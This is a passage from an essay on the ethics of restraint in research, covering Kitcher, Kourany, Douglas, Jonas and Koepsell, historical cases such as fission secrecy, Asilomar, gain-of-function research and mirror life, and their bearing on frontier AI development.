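3. People tend to think the belief has more support than it really has.
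4. The evidence will probably be inconclusive, so a careful assessor would give the belief a probability of about 0.5.
5. The bias is so strong that most people will treat this inconclusive evidence as near proof.
6. Researchers should not do things that they can expect to harm people who are already worse off than others.
7. So researchers should not pursue this question.

Let *p* be the chance that the public takes the research to support the belief, and *L* the resulting loss to the group. The expected effect on the group is then

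*p* × (−*L*) + (1 − *p*) × 0 = −*pL*.

This is negative whenever *p* is above zero, because the group has nothing to gain. The public's bias makes *p* large. If refuting the belief would help the group a little, the argument would depend heavily on how strong the bias is.

Kitcher supports his claims about bias with history. Since the nineteenth century, he says, scientists have repeatedly announced a biological basis for inequality, and the public has accepted each claim until critics showed that the evidence was poor. He concedes that establishing the claims about social effects would require detailed sociological work.

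One objection is that the same reasoning would have stopped Galileo and Darwin, whose theories also upset people. Kitcher replies that Galileo and Darwin contradicted what nearly everybody believed, so the public's bias worked against them. A scientist who announces racial differences in intelligence today, he argues, may contradict most colleagues but will find plenty of sympathy among the public. Kitcher also rejects appeals to a duty to seek the truth, because that duty would have to outweigh the duty to protect people who are already badly off, even when the research is unlikely to produce knowledge.

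Kitcher nevertheless opposes legal bans. If a government banned research into race and intelligence, many people would conclude that officials knew the answer and were hiding it. Prejudice would grow, and the banned researchers could present themselves as Galileo's heirs. He expects withdrawing public funds to have a similar effect. He doesn't expect individual conscience to work either, because the scientists most attracted to these questions will be the least likely to accept his premises. With no good way to enforce the moral duty, he turns to reforming how societies choose research, through an ideal he calls well-ordered science.

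Kitcher objects to bans because people can portray them as a cover-up. Victor argues that informal pressure from other scientists carries the same risk, so Kitcher has no good reason to prefer it. She adds that he overlooks the purpose of legal limits, which is to protect vulnerable people.

### Kourany's tighter limits and the replies

The philosopher Janet Kourany favours more formal limits. In a chapter of *Science and the Production of Ignorance* (Kourany and Carrier, 2020), she argues that scientists already accept restrictions that protect other people's rights. Since 1974, American law has provided for ethics boards to review federally funded research on human subjects, and since 1993 it has required publicly funded medical research to include women and minorities.

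Her third precedent is research on dangerous viruses. In 2001, Australian researchers accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. American researchers then built a live polio virus from mail-order DNA, and others reconstructed the influenza virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. Journal editors agreed to screen papers for potential harm, and the United States set up an advisory board on biosecurity.

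Kourany uses the virus studies to answer people who say that research on group differences would be harmless if society were not racist and sexist. Those studies would also have been much safer in a world without terrorists or laboratory accidents, but regulators had to deal with the world as it was. She proposes similar measures for social science, including guidelines for weighing harms against benefits, codes of ethics, and a national advisory board whose members could include advocates for racial, ethnic and gender groups.

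In *Two Millian Arguments*, Jaana Eigi (2012) responds to Kitcher by favoring more criticism of research over new limits on it. Her proposal is also an alternative to Kourany's. She draws on the philosopher Helen Longino, who holds that a scientific community produces objective knowledge only to the extent that it has public venues for criticism, shared standards for judging that criticism, a willingness to change in response, and equality of intellectual authority among its members. On this view, if researchers on group differences keep ignoring good criticism, others can refuse to treat their claims as knowledge while letting the research continue.

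This approach avoids a problem that Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin found in Kitcher's argument, which is that conscientious scientists who leave a field may leave it to people who don't care about the harm. But criticism can take years to work, and the damage may come sooner. Hicks, in *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, also thinks Eigi's kind of answer misses the point, because people object to racist science mainly on moral grounds and would still object if racist scientists answered every critic.

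In *Why Scholars Won't Research Group Differences*, Mercer argues that discouraging a line of research threatens academic freedom, because universities would have to interfere in funding, hiring, publication and teaching, and the damage would spread to other subjects. He cites the chemist Tomáš Hudlický, whose opinion article criticised preferential hiring, among other things. The journal retracted it after several members of its board resigned in protest. Hudlický was not studying group differences, so the case supports Mercer's claim that pressure spreads. However, Mercer opposes such pressure and compiled the list of cases himself, so it cannot show how common they are.

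In his 2001 book, Kitcher also rejects official discouragement, so the two largely agree on that point, but they differ on whether scientists should hold back voluntarily. Mercer thinks most people judge others as individuals, so findings about groups do little harm. Kourany cites experiments in which women did worse at mathematics after hearing that women have a genetic disadvantage in it. Later studies of related effects have had mixed results, and lower test scores in a laboratory are only indirect evidence of how published research affects society.

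### What carries over to AI

Most of Kitcher's premises do not fit frontier AI research. In his cases, research does harm by changing what people believe about a group. A model that can break into computer networks can do so regardless of what people believe about it, so public bias matters much less. Tests of a model's abilities also tend to give clearer answers than studies of race and intelligence, and the abilities can benefit many people, including the badly off. Somebody therefore has to weigh gains against losses, whereas Kitcher's argument involves no gains.

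His objection to bans also becomes weaker. A ban on research into race could strengthen the belief it was meant to suppress, but a ban on large training runs would not make any model more dangerous. It could still fail, for example if companies moved abroad or worked in secret.

Kitcher's point about fairness does apply to AI. If free inquiry harms people who are already badly off, its defenders cannot justify it solely by its value to the inquirers. His doubts about self-scrutiny also apply, perhaps with more force, since an AI researcher who owns shares in the company has money as well as curiosity at stake. Of the precedents Kourany uses, the virus studies are the closest to AI, because their danger also comes from what people can do with the result. Eigi's remedy is the least useful against this kind of danger, because critics who can discredit a false theory still cannot recall a model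 that people have downloaded.

### Negligence and recklessness

A more general argument for restraint applies to research on any subject. Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, argues that scientists are not exempt from the duties that all people share. She disputes the physicist Percy Bridgman's 1947 claim that scientists could accept no artificial limits on their tools or subject matter.

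Some jobs do reduce a person's ordinary duties. A defence lawyer, for example, need not report a client's past crime. But this works only because police and prosecutors have the job of uncovering crimes. In science, nobody else has the job of thinking about what each experiment could lead to. An outsider who took it on would have to follow the project at every stage, with the power to change it, and that would end the autonomy Bridgman wanted to protect. Douglas also denies that knowledge outranks everything else, because if it did, parents would let toxicologists test chemicals on their children.

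She borrows two definitions from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. A person who knowingly creates an unreasonable risk is reckless, and a person who creates one without noticing, but should have, is negligent. Suppose a landowner burns off brush during a dry summer and the fire spreads to a neighbour's property. He was reckless if he thought about the fire spreading and didn't care, and negligent if he never thought about it.

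Courts decide what someone should have noticed by asking what a reasonable person would have thought of in the same situation. Douglas thinks this standard is easier to apply to scientists than to most people, because scientists constantly discuss the implications of their work with one another. American judges sometimes express the standard as an inequality that Learned Hand proposed in 1947. If a precaution costs *B* and would prevent a harm of size *L* that has probability *P*, leaving it out is negligent when *B* < *P* × *L*. Under this rule, skipping a $1 million security review that would remove a 1% chance of $500 million in damage is negligent, because the expected damage is $5 million.

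One worry is that in a competitive industry, careless companies will set the standard for what is reasonable. Hand dealt with this problem too in 1932, when he held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few other tugs had them either, but he ruled that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care.

Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills were a side effect of its general training. That would not excuse a developer who never considered them, because models had been getting better at hacking for years, and a model that writes better code will often be better at finding flaws in code. A developer who trained such a model in 2026 without testing it for hacking would have been negligent. Anthropic did test the model, so the remaining question is whether the company was reckless.

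The answer depends on whether one is judging the decision to release the model or the decision to train it. Releasing it to everybody at once, before defenders could patch their software, would have been hard to justify. Anthropic instead staged the release through Project Glasswing, which is the kind of change in behaviour that Douglas prefers to abandoning research. The decision to train the model is harder to judge. Training created a risk that somebody would steal the model or that its safeguards would fail, and the people exposed to that risk had no say. Whether the risk was reasonable depends on how large it was, how much good the patches did, and whether a competitor would soon have built something similar.

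Douglas thinks prohibiting research is rarely justified, because nobody can be sure what a research programme will discover and people can often reduce the harm in other ways. According to *Scientific freedom and social responsibility* (Douglas, 2021), recent statements of scientists' duties have moved closer to her view and treat social responsibility as a condition of scientific freedom.

### Giving bad forecasts more weight

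Some philosophers would favour caution from the start when people disagree about whether a risk is reasonable. Hans Jonas proposed in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that people should give bad forecasts more weight than good ones when the stakes are high enough. He observed that evolution proceeds by small steps and can survive its mistakes, while modern technology takes large steps quickly. He also thought people had no right to risk humanity's existence to improve its condition, because humanity can live without the improvement. He allowed that a leader might take an enormous gamble to escape a terrible threat, but not to reach a wonderful future.

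The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected to precautionary rules of this kind in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that not acting has risks too, so a rule against taking risks can forbid every option. Suppose a project has a 99% chance of gaining 50 and a 1% chance of losing 1,000, so its average value is 49.5 − 10 = 39.5. If the researchers apply Jonas's rule by counting losses five times over, the value falls to 49.5 − 50 = −0.5, and they should stop. But if stopping also carries a 1% chance of losing 1,000, because the project would have produced a defence against a pandemic, then stopping is worth −50 with the same weighting, and going ahead is much better.

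Jonas's rule is most useful when the worst result of acting is clearly worse than the worst result of waiting. Human extinction is worse than a delay in curing diseases, so the rule favours waiting if AI research carries a real risk of extinction. But a long delay would also lead to many deaths, and Jonas did not say how much extra weight a bad forecast should get, so people who accept his rule can still disagree about a particular project.

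David Koepsell defends a narrower duty of restraint in *On Genies and Bottles*, an essay in TU Delft's *Philosophical Ethics*. American rules for experiments on people rest on respect for persons, beneficence and justice. He argues that scientists should apply these principles to everyone their research could affect, even if the research involves no human subjects. His clearest example is ice-nine, an imaginary form of water in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. It is solid at room temperature and freezes all the water it touches. Ice-nine does not occur in nature, so people need no protection from it unless somebody makes it, and Koepsell concludes that scientists should study it only in theory.

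Koepsell makes a similar argument about smallpox. After doctors eradicated the disease, the United States and the Soviet Union kept samples of the virus. Scientists now justify keeping them partly by the need to prepare for a smallpox attack. Koepsell thinks governments could have removed that danger by destroying the samples, but the polio virus made from mail-order DNA suggests that this would only have delayed it. He relies mainly on moral education, because he thinks policing scientists' inquiries is difficult at best and "Orwellian at worst".

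### "Someone else will do it anyway"

Researchers often answer calls for restraint by saying that somebody else will make the discovery if they do not. Koepsell calls this the "eventual" fallacy, because it would justify research into anything, however deadly. The argument also assumes that the researchers have good intentions and can control the result.

He accepts that the argument is sometimes strong and offers a rough rule. Research on something very dangerous is justified only if *L* + *P* > *R*, where *L* is the likelihood that others will discover and use it, *P* is the potential benefit of investigating it now, and *R* is the risk. He scores each out of 100. For ice-nine, *L* is 99, *P* is 0 and *R* is 100, so scientists should not investigate it. For smallpox, the scores are 70, 10 and 90, so they should not investigate it either.

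The rule has a flaw. Nobody can protect the world from ice-nine, so investigating it would be pointless however likely others were to make it. Yet by Koepsell's scoring, a benefit of 2 would be enough to justify the research. The mistake is to add a likelihood to a benefit. A better approach is to ask what difference one researcher's decision makes. Let *q* be the chance that somebody else would get the same result anyway, *H* the harm the result would do, and *D* the extra harm from getting it earlier. Going ahead then adds an expected harm of

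(1 − *q*) × *H* + *q* × *D*.

If *q* is 0.9, *H* is 1,000 and *D* is 50, the added harm is 100 + 45 = 145, far less than 1,000. So "someone else will do it" can be a good reason to think that one person's choice matters less than it seems, but not that it doesn't matter. The same reduction applies to benefits, so researchers who say that the harm would have happened without them cannot claim full credit for cures that would also have happened without them.

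Delaying a discovery can matter a great deal. Koepsell imagines a physicist who finds a way to double the power of a hydrogen bomb and expects others to be at least five years behind. Five years might be enough to agree on a treaty or, in other fields, to build defences first, as differential technological development aims to do. A respected scientist who publicly abandons a project and explains why may also lead others to reconsider, which would lower *q*.

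The argument that others would continue anyway is least convincing when everybody uses it. Suppose ten companies are developing the same dangerous system. Each thinks that withdrawing would change almost nothing because the other nine would continue. Each is right about the others, but only because they all reason the same way. If all ten withdrew, they could avoid nearly all the harm. The argument may excuse one company for not stopping alone, but it is no reason for that company to oppose an agreement that they all stop.

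A stronger version of the argument is that somebody else would do the work less carefully. A safety-minded AI company could use this argument to justify building models it considers dangerous. The argument holds only if the company is more careful than its rivals, remains so under commercial pressure, and does not speed up the race so much that the extra care is wasted.

### Whether frontier AI research is curiosity-driven

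Curiosity can make the possibility of harm easier to set aside. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, testified in 1954 that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and that you argue about what to do with it only after it works.

Oppenheimer said this at the hearing that led to the loss of his security clearance, while explaining why he had stopped opposing the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 he had chaired a committee that advised against a crash programme to build one, partly on moral grounds. By 1951, Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had found a much better design, and Oppenheimer doubted that the committee's report would have had the same tone if its members had known of it. He was answering hostile questions, and was describing how scientists behave rather than recommending it. But the new design made the weapon more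 likely to work, which should have made the moral objection more urgent.

AI researchers may feel a similar attraction to elegant problems, but that does not explain why companies pay for their work. The largest training runs need data centres that very few organisations can afford, and the companies expect to sell access to the resulting models. Other AI research, such as the mathematics of why large networks learn at all, has less to do with products, and much falls in between. Google's 2017 paper "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and tested it mainly on translation. The work had a practical aim but still led to uses that few people had planned, so unplanned uses do not come only from curiosity-driven research.

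Kitcher argues that researchers cannot show their work is pure just by describing their motives. He compares a biologist who clones animals to understand how embryos develop with one who wants to breed better pigs, and notes that many scientists have both aims to some degree. He also holds that research is pure only if the researcher is justified in ignoring its practical uses. A physicist working on very abstract theories of matter may meet this condition, but someone who improves the training of frontier models does not, however fascinating the problem, because everyone in the field knows that companies will use the improvement.

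The traditional defences of pure inquiry therefore cover frontier AI research only in part. Flexner and Bush were defending work that needed protection because it had no obvious use, but a commercial training run clearly has one. Mill's defence depends on open criticism, but AI companies keep many of their methods secret, and Eigi notes that Longino counted secrecy among the barriers to effective criticism. The argument from benefits forgone applies best, since stronger models might well speed up medicine and other sciences. But that argument relies on a forecast, so a company that tells investors and the public what good its next model will do cannot also claim that the consequences of its research are too unpredictable to judge.

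## What physicists and biologists foresaw, and what their restraint achieved

Physicists and biologists had to choose whether to go ahead or hold back long before AI companies did, and enough records survive to compare what they expected with what happened. For each case, the questions are who foresaw what, what they held back, whether the restraint lasted, and what was lost or prevented as a result.

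### Atomic energy before the discovery of fission

People imagined atomic weapons decades before anyone knew how to make one. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens 1986) traces the worry to 1903, when the chemist Frederick Soddy described the earth as a storehouse of explosives that might need only a detonator. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914. Two years later Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, said he hoped nobody would release the energy of the atom until people had learned to live in peace.

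By 1933 Rutherford had lost patience with such talk. He told a scientific meeting that anyone who thought people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine. The remark was true as he worded it, though it is now famous as a failed prediction, because physicists were spending far more energy on speeding up particles than they got back from the few that hit a nucleus. Newspapers dropped the condition. The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported only that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine.

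Rutherford's mistake, if he made one, was to expect no new phenomenon. Physicists had only seen atoms throw off small pieces, so they were astonished when Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in December 1938 that uranium could split roughly in half. As Popper's argument implies, nobody could have described fission in advance without discovering it, but Soddy and Wells had still been right about the kind of thing that might come.

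In the autumn of 1933, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to England from the Nazis, realised that if a neutron could make an atom release two neutrons, each of those could trigger another atom, and the reaction would grow by itself. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. Alex Wellerstein, a historian who writes the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, has read the patent and found that it describes neither a bomb nor a working reactor. Szilard's main example relied on a double neutron that nobody had observed, and he knew of no element that would release two neutrons for one. Wellerstein thinks it was reasonable for physicists to ignore Szilard. A review board in 1934 would probably have ignored him too, even though he was the one person preparing for the danger that turned out to be real.

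In 1935 Szilard also proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. He expected colleagues to find this "premature" until it was too late to act. Collingridge's book described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, 45 years later.

### The attempt to keep fission secret

After the discovery of fission, physicists needed to know whether a splitting uranium nucleus released enough neutrons to split others. Szilard, by then in New York, wanted to keep the answer from Germany. Enrico Fermi, working on the same question at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, but Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while he himself took it to mean assuming the worst and preparing for it.

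In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the French work, suggesting that they might have to stop publishing and promising to cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes what happened next, using the participants' letters and interviews. No cable came, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published the news that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia group had found the same thing, but Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay its papers just after German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia.

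Szilard and his friends then put together a workable scheme within weeks. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, so they could prove who had been first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists supported the plan, a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts, but Joliot-Curie refused in early April.

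He and his colleagues believed in open science, and they needed to publish first to attract money for nuclear power. They also doubted that everybody would keep an agreement that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. A press report had misled them into thinking the Washington group had already announced the important result. Weart suggests they might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

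On 22 April the French published their estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments. The French refusal to withhold the estimate did not start the nuclear arms race by itself, because earlier results were already known in Germany. According to *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023), the German army's head of weapons research told his staff to collect everything on fission as soon as he learned of the March results. An agreement in April would have kept the neutron estimate from the Germans, but they would still have had the idea of a chain reaction.

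Restraint worked better a year later. Szilard held back his own paper on reactors and persuaded Louis Turner at Princeton to hold back one on a possible route to plutonium. Two physicists at Berkeley then published the first step towards plutonium because they had not seen its connection with fission. Protests over their paper helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, to set up a committee that read papers before journals printed them. Within weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published on fission, without any government involvement. The fall of France had changed people's minds. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

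These physicists withheld publications but continued their research. Szilard drafted the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein asked President Roosevelt for his support, and many of the people who kept the secret later worked on the bomb. The secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that American journals no longer carried papers on fission. He concluded that the Americans were building a weapon and wrote to Stalin.

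### How much the graphite secret mattered

The secret most likely to have changed the war concerned graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them. Heavy water does this well but is very scarce, while graphite, a form of carbon, is easier to get. In 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper, but he agreed after George Pegram, a senior colleague, also asked him. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. The Germans continued with heavy water and never had enough. Weart thought in 1976 that publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

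Historians now have reason to doubt this. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) went back to the wartime reports and recalculated the measurements with modern data in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. Both sides had used the same wrong value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. The figures below are in millibarns, and a higher figure means the material absorbs more neutrons.

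| Material | Wartime figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite (Germany, 1941) | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Early American graphite (1942) | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Purest American graphite (1942) | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | 7.5 in Germany, 4.9 in America | 3.2 |

A German theorist had calculated that a chain reaction would fail above 7.8, so the Siemens graphite was borderline even after correction. It contained too much boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, reported the boron in April 1941. The German army knew about the boron when it reviewed the project in 1942, but judged that nobody could make purer carbon in practice. The Americans had found unusually clean petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. Germany had received no American petroleum coke since January 1940, and it needed its other coke for steel.

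The Germans would have learned from Fermi's figure that the impurities were to blame, but Hanle told them that anyway, and they would still have needed clean coke. Perhaps they would have searched harder for some in 1940, before the shortages got worse, so keeping the figure secret may have had a small effect. The AI safety organisation MIRI takes a similar view of Szilard's campaign as a whole in *New report* (2015), a summary of research on his efforts. It judges that he probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average over the ways events could have gone, but that this may not have mattered much because the Germans were far behind for other reasons.

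Popp and de Klerk argue that scientists on the German nuclear project, and even the army's weapons office, deliberately avoided progress so that Nazi leaders would not take an interest in a bomb. The project employed fewer than a hundred people and cost about a thousandth as much as the American one. If they are right, this was the most effective restraint of the war, though nobody recorded it. But their evidence consists largely of things the scientists did not do, and most of these omissions could also be explained by scarce materials and a belief that a bomb would take too long.

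### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that they might create a germ that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments. Berg had already postponed one of his own after other biologists objected. As far as anyone knows, laboratories respected the moratorium.

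The pause lasted until February 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Attendance was by invitation only. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, counted 155 participants, including 21 from the news media. After three days the organisers drafted a statement, which the participants debated section by section and voted on by show of hands. They agreed almost unanimously that most of the research should resume with proper containment of the organisms.

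The published version, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, matched precautions to four levels of estimated risk:

| Estimated risk | Typical precautions |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking at work |
| Low | Access for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, organisms that grow poorly outside it |
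| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, organisms whose growth researchers can confine to the laboratory |

They also wanted scientists to keep deferring a few experiments, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous germs. They admitted that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first", so they proposed starting with strict rules and changing them as people learned more. Collingridge later recommended correctable decisions of this kind.

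The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, turned the principles into guidelines in June 1976. At a 1977 meeting, infectious disease specialists concluded that the weakened laboratory bacterium most researchers used was very unlikely to start an epidemic. In 1979 an NIH team reported that, in a mouse test of one of the feared scenarios, the altered bacteria were far less infectious than the virus whose DNA they carried. The NIH began to relax the rules that year and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s.

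Asilomar therefore resembles the worthwhile delay in the earlier worked example. The moratorium delayed some experiments by several months, and the strict rules made others more expensive for a few years. Meanwhile, researchers learned enough to revise the rules. The restraint may have prevented no harm, because the bacteria were probably harmless. James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, soon decided that the fears were exaggerated. He may have been right about the bacteria, but in 1974 nobody had done the tests to show it.

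### Who set the agenda at Asilomar

Most criticism of the meeting concerns what the scientists left out. GMWatch (2025), a group that campaigns against genetically modified food, quotes the historian Charles Weiner, who wrote that the organisers excluded human genetic engineering and possible abuses of the research, and that the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends." Roy Curtiss, a biologist who took part, told Greenfieldboyce (2025), an NPR reporter, that the scientists "were essentially evaluating their own work". Only four non-scientists took part. One of them recalls in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that his task was to warn the scientists how severely society would punish them if a dangerous organism escaped.

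A narrow agenda was practical because scientists could answer a question about laboratory safety in three days, but could not have settled the future of human genetic engineering in that time. But when experts meet to discuss how to do something safely, they tend to assume that somebody should do it. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that Asilomar became a model in which scientists govern themselves to keep the public's trust, and that in the long run this has caused distrust instead.

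Cambridge, Massachusetts, involved its residents in the decision. In 1976 Harvard needed the city's permission to build a special laboratory for recombinant DNA, according to the Science History Institute's podcast *Distillations*. The city council halted the riskier experiments for several months and asked a board of residents, most of them without scientific training, to study the question. The board recommended letting the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. Cambridge now has more than 250 biotechnology companies. Many scientists had feared that residents would ban the research. Cambridge is only one city, but its residents did not do so after hearing the evidence.

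About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 to mark the anniversary of the 1975 meeting. *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026), a Making Science Public essay comparing the two meetings, describes the 1975 scientists as taking responsibility partly by declaring it in front of witnesses. However, the 1975 organisers, who recorded the discussions, asked the National Academy of Sciences not to let anyone copy or distribute the tapes.

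Asilomar has become a standard comparison for new technologies, from gene editing to AI. Noema's *The Humility Of Bioscientists* (2026) contrasts cautious biologists with AI developers who want to move as fast as possible. In October 2026, after some AI leaders called for a slowdown, Here & Now's *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (2026) considered the 1974 moratorium as a possible lesson. Fountain (2026), in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, describes slowing down as a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to do it unless everybody does.

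Incentives explain more of the difference than humility does. The 1974 moratorium meant a delay of a few months for relatively few laboratories. Most of the American ones depended on public grants, so the NIH could later enforce the rules by withholding money. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* lists Merck, General Electric and Searle among the companies that sent scientists to Asilomar, but no company yet had a business that depended on the research. AI companies have enormous investments at stake and no common funder that could refuse them money. Joliot-Curie's position in 1939 was closer to theirs, because he expected rivals to publish if he did not and needed credit for his results to fund his next experiments.

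### Research on dangerous pathogens

Biologists who study dangerous germs have found it harder to agree than the Asilomar scientists did. The Australian mousepox experiment that Kourany cites is the usual example of an unforeseen danger. The researchers were trying to control mouse plagues with a virus that would make mice infertile, but they produced a deadly one. They hesitated to publish because of what the result might imply for smallpox, but published in full in 2001. Later that year two other Australian scientists, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, wrote in the same journal that earlier studies had made the outcome predictable. If they were right, a reviewer who knew those studies could have warned the mousepox researchers.

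The dispute over H5N1 bird flu also began after the experiments were over, in 2011. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each produced a form that could spread through the air between ferrets. Both groups said the results would help health officials recognise dangerous strains in nature. Critics feared an accident or an attack. In December the US government's biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

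In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which they eventually extended to a year. The board changed its mind in March, after reading revised papers and hearing new evidence, for example that ferrets infected through the air had not died. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. Officials had also failed to find a practical way to give the details only to people who needed them. Both papers appeared in full within a few months, while the pause on new experiments was still in effect.

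The argument then turned to how likely an accident was. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby started from records of American high-security laboratories, which suggested that in any year about 0.2% of them would have an accidental infection. They assumed that an infection with a highly transmissible flu had a 5% to 60% chance of spreading widely. The chance of causing a pandemic, per laboratory per year, was then between

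0.002 × 0.05 = 0.01% and 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.12%.

Fouchier replied with an estimate for his own laboratory that accounted for its safeguards, such as vaccinated staff and sealed cabinets. He estimated less than one pandemic in billions of years. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 100,000, although both sides were experts who could read each other's calculations. They disagreed mainly about whether the average record of other laboratories applies to a very careful one. Safeguards that look independent can fail together, for instance if a tired worker skips several, so Fouchier's figure was probably far too low, though his critics' figure may have been too high for his laboratory.

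In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the American government stopped funding new "gain-of-function" experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. Here the term means research that could make a germ spread more easily or cause worse disease. The pause halted 21 projects, though the NIH later exempted ten of them. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. Only a handful of projects went through that review in the following years. During the pause, officials commissioned a very long study of risks and benefits, but the government still had to make its decision without a reliable estimate of how often an experiment would cause a disaster.

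The COVID-19 pandemic made the subject political, because many people suspected the virus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran and suspended it in the United States until officials wrote a new policy, which he gave them 120 days to do. That summer the NIH suspended dozens of projects, including research on tuberculosis, and scientists complained they could not tell what the order covered. Officials missed the deadline and did not issue the policy, with its list of seven outcomes, until 2026. Trump had also asked for a plan to cover research without federal funding, but the policy left that to Congress.

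American policy on these experiments has changed repeatedly since 2011, usually after an accident or a public scandal. Nobody has shown that any of the pauses prevented an outbreak. The drawbacks of restraint are more visible than its benefits because delayed projects are easier to count than outbreaks that never happened.

### Mirror life

Biologists who warned about mirror life spoke up much earlier. Many molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same version of its main building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite version throughout, and some biologists had wanted to build one to better understand how life works.

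In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should build a mirror cell, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. They included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had been working towards one and stopped. They feared that immune systems, which recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, would fail to notice a mirror bacterium, and that the predators that normally eat bacteria would be unable to digest it. It might then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. They thought such a cell was at least a decade away.

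This is close to the best moment for restraint that the Collingridge dilemma allows, because scientists can describe the danger and no industry or treatment depends on mirror bacteria yet. Stopping sacrifices little, especially because the 38 scientists did not object to making individual mirror molecules, some of which could become long-lasting drugs. The scientists also came from the field they wanted to limit, so they were hard to dismiss as ignorant of it or hostile to it.

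Their forecast is harder to test than the Asilomar scientists' was. Biologists could test the fears of 1974 on weakened bacteria in sealed laboratories. Nobody can test a mirror bacterium without making one, so the evidence has to come from mirror molecules and general knowledge of immunity. A mirror bacterium might starve in nature, because much of the food there would have the wrong shape for it. The authors replied that some bacteria can live on nutrients that have no mirror image. If the worst case is as bad as they think, even a fairly small chance of it would outweigh what biologists could learn from a mirror cell.

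The appeal has attracted support. Participants in the 2025 Asilomar meeting issued statements on emerging risks, including mirror life, according to the MIT Media Lab's *Kevin Esvelt and the Spirit of Asilomar*. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium the same year. The remaining dispute in 2026 is mainly about how many of the steps towards a mirror bacterium should be off limits. The hardest case is a mirror version of the ribosome, which makes a cell's proteins. It would make mirror drugs much easier to produce but also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biologist whose laboratory works on mirror molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that fear of an organism that is still a distant prospect should not stop useful chemistry.

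So far the restraint has held, but it has hardly been tested, because few laboratories could make much progress towards a mirror cell anyway. A better test will come when an intermediate step becomes feasible and a company or government wants to take it.

### What famous cases leave out

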